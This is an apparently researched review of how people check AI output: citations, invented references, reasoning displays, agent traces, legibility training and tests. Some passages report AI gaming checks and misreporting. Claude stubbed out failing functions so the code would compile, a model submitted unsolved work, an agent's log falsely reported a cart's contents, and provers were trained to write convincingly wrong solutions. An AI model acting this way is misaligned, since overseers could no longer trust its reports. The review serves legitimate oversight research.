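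People also check in ways that a record of hovers and clicks would miss. About a quarter of the survey respondents mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, often through a search engine. Others just read it through for anything odd. The stakes were also low in the experiments, whereas many survey respondents said they check when the work matters or when a mistake would embarrass them. Some respondents probably exaggerated how much they check, since checking sounds responsible. But respondents were also frank about why they don't check. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

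About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This saves a lot of effort, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it fails when the error is hard to spot. Links are most useful for claims that are wrong but plausible, and these readers have no reason to check such claims.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reader who opens a link may find a real source that doesn't support the claim. Such mismatches are harder to count than invented sources, because someone has to read the source and understand the claim. The available measurements are partial.

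UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve documents before answering. These rates don't separate invented cases from real ones that the tools misread.

Ouyang and Narechania also graded 1,517 chatbot references, which they collected in July 2025. On a four-point scale for accuracy, ChatGPT's references averaged 3.25 and those of Qwen, a Chinese model, averaged 2.27. For relevance to the question, the averages ranged from 3.52 for Claude to 2.03 for Qwen. These grades measure the quality of the source, and an accurate, relevant page may still not contain the claim it is cited for. The models are also more than a year old.

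Court records show that the problem also occurs outside tests. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to December 2025, found that invented citations were the most common type, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Jung, Yoo and colleagues warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* (2026) that citations that don't support their claims could distort medical risk estimates and treatment recommendations.

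Sources also support answers to different degrees. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, imagine a company report stating that total revenue reached $847.2 million. If a user asks for the revenue, the AI can quote that sentence. If the user asks whether the company is doing well, the AI might link to the same sentence, but its answer also depends on an unstated view of what counts as doing well. Reading the source would confirm the figure but wouldn't test that view.

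They suggest that interfaces should label each claim as a quotation, a paraphrase or an inference, so readers know which claims to check more carefully. They propose this as a research idea and haven't tested it on readers. It would probably help with summaries that mix many copied facts with a few judgements, if the AI labels the judgements correctly.

### Invented references in courts and journals

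Invented references have reached judges and entered the published medical literature in large numbers, even though finding out whether a source exists should be the easy part of checking a citation. A lawyer can search for a case by name, and a scientist can paste a title into a database.

In the best-known court case, from 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Most such court cases since then involve people representing themselves, according to a database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The database contained 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI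 Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin added 462 cases to his database in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem because there are so few cases overall.

Charlotin's database tracks decisions in which a court found or discussed AI-generated material, so it can't show how often people catch invented citations before filing, or how many nobody catches. Charlotin says the total number of fake citations in court filings must be larger. In each confirmed case, the person who filed the document didn't catch the error, but the court's own check did.

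Courts have an advantage in catching false citations because the other side has a strong reason to look up every case, while scientific papers rarely have an opponent. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, describes how Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper's grammar and formatting. The tool added a nonexistent reference without telling him, and he learned of it only when the journal asked. Topaz studies AI and knew about hallucinations, but he had little reason to reread his references after a grammar check. A diff between the two versions would have shown him the added reference.

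Topaz then led *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*), an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The team's program searched for references to papers that don't exist and found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers.

| Publication period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

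The rate rose about tenfold in a little over two years. The audit can't establish that AI caused the rise, since paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct also produce invented references. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers left out references without an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. They also estimated how many flagged references were really invented, but not how many invented ones the program missed. The true rates could therefore be higher.

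Invented references are convincing partly because they look like evidence. Topaz and colleagues observe that many are correctly formatted, name real researchers and have plausible dates. A reader who doesn't look them up sees nothing wrong, much like the people who gave extra trust to random citations.

Checking also takes a lot of time, even though each check is quick. If a paper has 40 references and each takes a minute to look up, then at the 2026 rate an editor would have to spend about 185 hours checking 277 papers to find one with an invented reference. Unsurprisingly, few people do this by hand. It is also easy to leave the checking to someone else. Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking", although 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

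A program can do this check with far less effort than people can. The audit used one to check 97 million references. Journals and courts could run such a program on every submission, which would leave people more time to judge whether the real sources support what the author wrote.

Readers can check whether a source exists only if the reference is specific enough to look up. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) examined the references that five AI systems gave when answering questions about a type of children's surgery. All 47 references from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, were verifiable. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40, but only 3 were fully verifiable, because 34 mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify the document. Counting only invented references would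 therefore miss that a doctor could have checked very little of what Gemini cited. The samples were small, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### What a link cannot show

Even when a link leads to a real passage that fully supports the claim, the passage itself can be wrong. One participant in the Traceable Text study found an error in their own medical note after reading it with links, but knowing their own history gave them an advantage that a reviewer of a stranger's file usually lacks.

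Links help readers least with finding omissions because they are attached only to what the AI wrote. A basketball summary could link every number correctly and never mention the player who scored the most points. Neither the SymGen study nor the Traceable Text study tested whether readers notice such omissions. The seeded errors in the first were wrong numbers, and the hallucinations in the second were claims that contradicted the notes or went beyond them.

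Traceable Text does include a feature that could help readers find omissions. Its links also work in reverse, and holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary covers. Any passage left unhighlighted is either missing from the summary or covered there but not linked by the AI. Two participants noticed passages in their own notes that they wanted to understand but that the summary didn't address.

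This is practical for a 300-word note. In a long patient file, most of the text would remain unhighlighted, because a summary is meant to leave most things out. The doctor would still have to decide which omitted passages mattered. Kambhamettu and colleagues also worry that links could discourage people from reading the whole source, including the parts the summary left out.

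## Do laid-out reasoning steps and agent records help reviewers?

A link can show where an AI found a fact, but many answers come from several steps of work, such as a calculation, a diagnosis or half an hour of browsing, and don't appear in any single passage. To check such an answer without redoing the work, a reviewer needs to see the steps. Researchers have tried several ways of showing them, on tasks from school maths to radiology, with quite different results.

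### School maths in four formats

A language model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is usually a few paragraphs of plain text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether people find more mistakes when the same steps appear in a more structured form. They gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school maths problems. The students said whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong, with no time limit.

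Each student saw only one of four formats: plain text, the text shown one step at a time, the steps as lines of simple code, or the steps as a graph with boxes for quantities and arrows for operations. The last three also put the problem next to the solution, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

One of the problems asks for the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long. Here is a solution with an invented mistake, first as text:

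> The width is 10 tiles of 6 inches, which is 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length is 20 tiles of 6 inches, which is 120 inches, or 12 feet. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

And as a simplified graph:

```
10 tiles × 6 in  →   60 in  →   5 ft  ┐
                                      ├ × →  60 sq ft
20 tiles × 6 in  →  120 in  →  12 ft  ┘
```

The length should be 10 feet and the area 50 square feet. The graph shows the two conversions one above the other. The lower row has exactly twice as many inches as the upper one but more than twice as many feet, so at least one conversion must be wrong. A reader of the text can notice this too, but first has to find the four numbers in two sentences.

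| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People gave significantly more correct verdicts with each of the three structured formats than with plain text. The three did not differ significantly from one another in correct verdicts, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, probably because of a copying mistake, so it is safer to rely on the comparisons between pairs of formats. Because the structured formats shared several features, the experiment can't separate the benefit of the graph from that of other features, such as listing the problem's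 numbers alongside.

### When nine out of ten solutions are wrong

Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained an error. Each error was of a different type, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups.

The percentages in the first column are therefore not detection rates, although the paper's abstract describes them that way. They combine two things:

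correct verdicts = 0.9 × (share of wrong solutions caught) + 0.1 × (share of right solutions accepted)

The second share could be anything from 0 to 100%, so students caught between 71% and 82% of the wrong solutions with plain text, and between 84% and 95% with the graph. These ranges don't overlap, so students with the graph caught more errors on average, regardless of how they treated the correct solutions.

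The study provides very little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution, or about 31 per format. A format that only made students more suspicious would have improved their scores. This matters outside the experiment, where most solutions are right and false alarms can easily outnumber the errors caught.

The results for identifying the faulty step are better evidence, because a student who is merely suspicious still has to work out which of four to seven steps is wrong. The graph's advantage was larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between right and wrong solutions, but explain that equal numbers would have required 18 problems per student, which they feared would tire the students.

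### Three studies of agent traces

A maths solution of this kind fits on one screen, but the trace of an AI agent that browses the web may record dozens of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a team from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington studied how people check the traces of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and writes code. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

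In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and reviewed its work using the normal trace, which shows the plan, screenshots, and each action with the agent's reasons for it. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. Many complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

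The second study tried three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand from real traces:

| Display | What it contains | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

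People did best with the requirements list but also took longest. The seemingly large difference on wrong answers comes from about 23 judgements per display, of which people got 9 right with the flowchart and 15 with the list. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find. For some tasks the researchers counted "insufficient information" as correct, and seeing unmet requirements in the list may have encouraged people to give that answer. The times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons.

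In the third study, a fairer test, twelve new participants each reviewed four answers with the normal trace and four with a new interface. Each set had two right answers and two wrong ones. The new interface kept the trace but added lists of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers rotated the tasks between the two interfaces and asked people to spend about five minutes on each task.

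| Measure | Normal trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is each difference divided by how much the results typically vary, and 0.8 counts as large. The intervals are very wide. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, and only the interval for confidence excludes zero, barely.

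The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface. The small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which people had rejected when using the normal trace.

Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an accepted answer was correct. With the normal trace, average confidence was 5.1 for correctly accepted answers and 3.6 for wrongly accepted ones, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. An organisation that sent reviewers' least certain decisions for a second check would have lost most of the benefit. This comparison rests on only 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, so it needs repeating with more people.

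### Why a reasonable process reassured people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Judging the agent's steps did sometimes help. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check on whether a reviewer had children.

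But an agent can have a good plan and carry it out badly. For the aquarium question, a sensible plan is to look up the daily and annual prices, multiply the daily cost by four, and subtract. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. The reader recognises the plan as the one she would have followed, and nothing in the chart prompts her to check whether each step worked. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may then make her less likely to look further.

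The requirements list reduces this problem by directing reviewers to the result instead of the agent's steps, and by showing what the agent failed to find. But it can also give false reassurance. In the third study, each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, which the researchers took from the agent's own reasoning. A requirement that the agent wrongly judged to be met therefore got a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

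People also checked what was easiest to check. Many went over the arithmetic or confirmed that the text matched the screenshots, but missed a mistake elsewhere. The arithmetic can be correct even if the agent took a number from the wrong page.

Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the interfaces, because someone who finds the answer independently doesn't need a good trace. The detection rate may also be lower than 54% in everyday use, since several participants said they wouldn't normally make that much effort, particularly when little was at stake.

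### Explanations for radiologists

Radiologists know much more about their task than the agent's reviewers did about aquarium tickets, so they might be better at spotting faulty steps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 radiologists in the United States and gave them 20 real cases each. Every case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. One group had no AI help, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, each in a different format.

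| Advice | AI's answer was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

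Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw a single diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to radiologists being better able to assess the AI's reasoning. The last column gives this explanation little support, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

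Better advice probably explains at least part of the difference. Asking a model to reason step by step can change its answer, and here the model diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with reasoning and 15 without. That one additional correct case could account for several of the 7.2 points. The radiologists were also somewhat more willing to follow correct advice when it came with reasoning. The AI was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so trusting it more usually improved their scores.

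Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit. They note that this excludes some of the cases where AI help could matter most. The results suggest that asking the AI for reasoning improved the final diagnoses, but not that it helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

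The clearest warning comes from the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists usually followed its first suggestion even when it was wrong, though doctors routinely consider several diagnoses and might be expected to use such a list to think more broadly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so people are less likely to think of others. Radiologists in all three groups found the AI's help similarly useful, so asking them which format they liked would not have revealed the problem.

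### Training a model to write solutions people can check

The studies discussed so far changed how an interface displays a model's work. Another approach is to train the model to write work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution legible if a person or another system can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

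OpenAI researchers found that ordinary training can make a model's solutions less legible. When they rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer to school maths problems, its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its writing eventually became mostly unintelligible. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as when judging solutions produced after less training.

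The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions, including those that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
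2. The prover trains against the new verifier, in both roles.

To reward the prover, the researchers have it write several solutions to the same problem. For each one they take s, the verifier's score minus the average score for the group:

- if s is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky), the reward is s
- if s is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −s
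- if s is zero or negative, the reward is −1

A helpful prover is rewarded most for a correct solution that the verifier finds unusually convincing, and penalized most for a wrong one that is just as convincing. In the sneaky role, the prover produces new kinds of error, because a trick works less well once the verifier has trained on it and the prover has to find another.

In one example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before training, the model writes Shawna's age as 3² = 9. The number is right, but squaring Aliya's age works only because she is 3. After five rounds of training, the model writes out each relationship, followed by the multiplication that matches it, and gets 45 for the father's age.

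The errors in the sneaky solutions also became harder to spot. After one round, the model writes that 5 × 9 = 36, which most readers would catch. After three rounds, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get 15, then multiplies by 5 again to get 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic, as many participants in the Microsoft study did, would miss the error.

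### What people gained and what the model lost

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions legible to a small model are also legible to people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and, after excluding four who did no better than chance, had 15,983 judgements. Unlike in Zhou and colleagues' study, each person saw similar numbers of right and wrong solutions, so marking everything wrong would not have produced a high score.

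Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the model's solutions before this training. The method therefore preserved legibility, but didn't improve it, while the model got better at maths.

The legible model was also less accurate, gaining only about half as much as the model trained purely on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other.

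The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover never became much harder to fool. In both cases the solutions became hard to read, although Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might have helped.

These experiments used problems with known answers because the training has to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. A company could use the same method for tax calculations it has already checked, but applying it to strategic advice would be harder because the company might never learn which answers were right. The evidence that people also struggle with sneaky solutions from later rounds is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have improved or become tired.

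Kim and Lee try to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator is then meant to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their test, the translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people, so it isn't yet known whether the translations help human reviewers.

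A good translation makes an answer easier to check, but it may not describe how the solver found it. That is fine for a maths problem, where a valid argument is enough, but not when someone is investigating why an agent deleted a file.

Other recent work measures legibility with AI models instead of people. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. They gave weaker models the first part of each one and recorded whether they could finish the problem. Overall, more accurate models wrote slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate model ranked eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. But a more capable model's reasoning wasn't always harder to use, since the models with the third and fourth highest accuracy ranked first and third for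 usefulness.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) offers some support for the original OpenAI result. Training only for correctness again produced the least legible reasoning, while training a model to write down the reasoning it relies on made that reasoning easier to follow. However, an AI model scored the legibility, and training only for correctness lowered the score by just 2.1 points.

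### Why the system's own account is weak evidence

In the first Microsoft study, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the browser showed only two. The agent's incorrect information about the cart had led to both the error and the report of success, so reading the log more carefully would not have helped. The green ticks in the third study had the same weakness.

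Training can make this worse. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, not for being right. In the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned what the verifier would accept. The verifier was a small language model, not a person, but training on human approval similarly rewards a system for writing accounts that reviewers like.

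A reviewer can treat an account as a list of claims to check or as testimony that something happened. If she checks the claims, it matters little who wrote them. Anyone can confirm that 120 inches is 10 feet, and she can check the Shawna solutions line by line against the question. If she takes the account as testimony, for example that the agent searched the whole site or found the official price, she has to trust the system she is supposed to be reviewing. One participant said of the agent's claim to have searched thoroughly, "I can't really check that."

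Records from outside the agent are better for claims of the second kind. A screenshot of the cart, a receipt from the shop or a log from the database would have exposed the missing item. Even these leave gaps if the agent decides which ones to show. For example, a screenshot of one ticket price doesn't reveal that the next page lists a cheaper one.

### Structured records for research

Some researchers want to apply similar ideas to scientific papers, whose steps are often scattered across text, tables and code. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has made plausible papers easy to write without making them much easier to check. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim but writes it up as prose, so every reviewer has to reconstruct those links.

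Ma proposes that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint", a graph of the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, joined by labelled links such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reviewer could then examine one part of the argument at a time. The author would do extra work once to save work for every later reader. So far there is a prototype.

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, go further and propose making the structured record the main product of research. Their "agent-native research artifact" has four parts: the scientific argument, the code, the raw results and a history of what the researchers tried, including failures. The history could help reviewers notice omissions that are hard to spot in an ordinary paper. A reader who learns that a team tried 20 analyses before one worked would treat that one with more caution. An organisation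 could also withhold the raw results from an AI agent trying to reproduce them, so the agent couldn't copy the expected numbers.

Liu and colleagues tested these records on AI agents. With the records, the agents answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% when they had the paper and its code, and reproduced 64.4% of results instead of 57.4%. Neither proposal has been tested on human reviewers. A link labelled "supports" might reassure reviewers in the same way as a green tick, although it is only the opinion of the author, or of an AI if the software fills in the record automatically, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

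### Where structure helped

| Study | Where the errors were | Errors caught | Time and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: graph instead of text | In the steps on the screen | More | Slightly faster, but not significantly |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, third study: requirements added to a trace | In what the agent did or found on websites | The same number | Possibly faster at catching errors, and more confident after missing them |
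| Spitzer and colleagues: reasoning instead of a bare diagnosis | In the AI's medical judgement | About the same share, despite better diagnoses overall | Similar ratings of how helpful the AI was |
| Kirchner and colleagues: training for legibility | In the steps on the screen | Overall judgements as accurate as before training | About as fast as before training |

The most plausible explanation for this pattern is that the tasks differed in whether reviewers could detect errors from what was on the screen. In the maths problems, the question contained every fact that a student needed, so each error contradicted something on the screen, and a better layout could bring the contradicting parts together. In the agent tasks, the trace could be consistent throughout and still be wrong about a website, so reviewers had to check the website itself, however the trace was arranged. The radiologists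 were in between, because they had the scans in front of them but needed expert judgement to tell whether a step was right.

Other differences between the studies may have contributed. The students had to name the faulty step, which forced them to examine every one, while the agent's reviewers only had to accept or reject the answer. Errors appeared in 90% of the maths solutions, half of the agent's answers in the third study, and 20% to 35% of the medical advice, depending on the format. People may check more carefully when they keep finding mistakes. The agent study was also so small that it could easily have missed a real improvement.

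A reader can check the regional total in Husain's revenue answer from the page alone, but has to run the query to learn whether it returned those figures.

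## What do tests and machine-checked proofs settle, and what is left for a person to check?

A database can run the query behind a revenue figure in a few seconds, and the reviewer doesn't have to follow how it searches the tables. Tests and formal proofs also let a machine do most of the checking, which leaves the reviewer the smaller job of finding out whether the machine checked the right thing.

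### A wrong function that passes its tests

Suppose someone asks an AI for a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore, such as "aa_bb". The AI writes this Python code and four tests:

```python
import re

def is_joined(text):
    return bool(re.search(r"^[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+$", text))

assert is_joined("aa_bb") == True
assert is_joined("aa bb") == False
assert is_joined("Aa_bb") == False
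assert is_joined("") == False
```

The pattern matches some lowercase letters followed, one or more times, by an underscore and more lowercase letters. All four tests pass, but the function also accepts "aa_bb_cc", and the person wanted exactly two words. None of the tests has three words, so a reviewer who only saw them pass would miss the error.

She could change the pattern to `^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$` and add a fifth test, but the tests would still not cover every case. In Python, the dollar sign also matches just before a line break at the end of a text, so the corrected function accepts "aa_bb" followed by a line break. Whether that matters depends on where the text goes next.

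*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) uses an exercise from a popular collection of programming problems. The instruction doesn't say how many words to allow, so an AI could reasonably read it either way. Only the person who wants the function can decide which reading the missing test should check for.

### Using tests to find out what someone wants

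Fakhoury and colleagues built a tool, TiCoder, that asks the user for such decisions before it shows any code. The AI writes several versions of a function and several tests, and the tool runs every test on every version. It then picks the test that splits the versions most evenly between passing and failing. Each test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. If three of five versions accept "aa_bb_cc" and two reject it, the score is 2/3, while a test that all five pass scores 0. The user decides whether the chosen test should pass, and the tool discards every version whose result doesn't match that decision.

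The researchers tried this on 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had a 15-minute limit and five versions of the code, four wrong ones written by an AI and a correct one from the problem collection.

| What the assistant did | Correct answers | Average time | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed all five versions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
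| First asked whether two tests should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asked for the correct results of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Each percentage is based on only about 15 judgements, and part of the benefit comes from having fewer versions to read, because the tests always removed one or two of the wrong ones.

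The wording of a test can affect how people check it. In one task, which was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, the first test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6, so the answer was 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Some of those who agreed had perhaps not worked it out, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have caught a test that wrongly expected 3. In another task, though, both tests expected the wrong result, and everyone who had to pass or fail them noticed.

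If the person makes a mistake at this stage, the tool discards the correct version, and careful reading afterwards can't recover it. In an experiment that replaced the person with a simulated user who never made mistakes, asking up to five questions raised the AI's accuracy by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users would gain less because they do make mistakes.

### Watching the code run

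Programmers can also check code by looking at the values it produces as it runs. They can add print statements and rerun the program, but this is slow enough that many just read the code. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that shows these values next to each line and updates them with every edit. Of the 17 participants, mostly students, eight had the live display and nine had an ordinary "run" button.

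One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair in a tie. In "tctcagag", for example, "tc" and "ag" both appear twice, so the answer is "ag". None of the five AI suggestions was correct, but three people accepted a suggestion that handled ties wrongly. In a second task, about a table of dogs, three ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. All six failures came from the group without the live display. With so few people, the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = 0.21 for each task), and neither were the differences in time or confidence.

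Of the three people, one never ran the code. The other two ran only one suggestion each and overlooked the tie, and one of them relied on a comment describing alphabetical ordering that the code did not implement. Checking the output in the live display took almost no effort, but it could reveal the error only because the sample string contained a tie.

### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

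Professional software has far more tests than these exercises, but passing them doesn't make a change acceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent gets credit for a problem if its patch (its change to the code) passes a set of tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches from three of the projects, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

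The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect taste or changed standards, so METR divided the AI's approval rates by 0.68 to allow for this. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have revealed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour don't measure. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) lists what reviewers are responsible for checking, such as the overall design, clear names, and whether the change meets the requirements. Tests of behaviour don't measure most of that list either.

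The result is weak evidence of what agents could do with feedback, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write more acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automated checks.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR asked maintainers to review patches that had failed on 27 problems, and found this for only 1 of them.

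An agent trying to pass a check may also find a way to do so without doing the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes telling Claude to get all the parts of a program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. An agent's decision to submit its work is even weaker evidence that it has solved the task. In a set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak reports, one model submitted its work every time, but an outside test found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

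### How Sumner checked a million lines

Sumner's project was much larger than any of these patches. He wanted to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In May 2026, about 64 copies of Claude converted its 535,496 lines in 11 days while he supervised. The diff added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a working year to read it.

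| Checker | What it checked |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | That the code obeyed the language's rules, which prevent many memory errors. It found about 16,000 errors at one stage |
| Bun's existing tests | That the new program behaved like the old one, in about 60,000 tests on Linux and similar numbers on other systems |
| Other copies of Claude | Each change, with two reviewers looking for bugs |
| Sumner | The translation guide, a lot of the code next to the original, whether the AI reviewers caught real discrepancies, and whether the tests were running instead of being skipped |

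All the automated results depended on Sumner's last check, because a test can't detect a failure if it never runs. He merged the rewrite into the main version of the code once every test passed on all six platforms, but he was not yet confident enough to release it.

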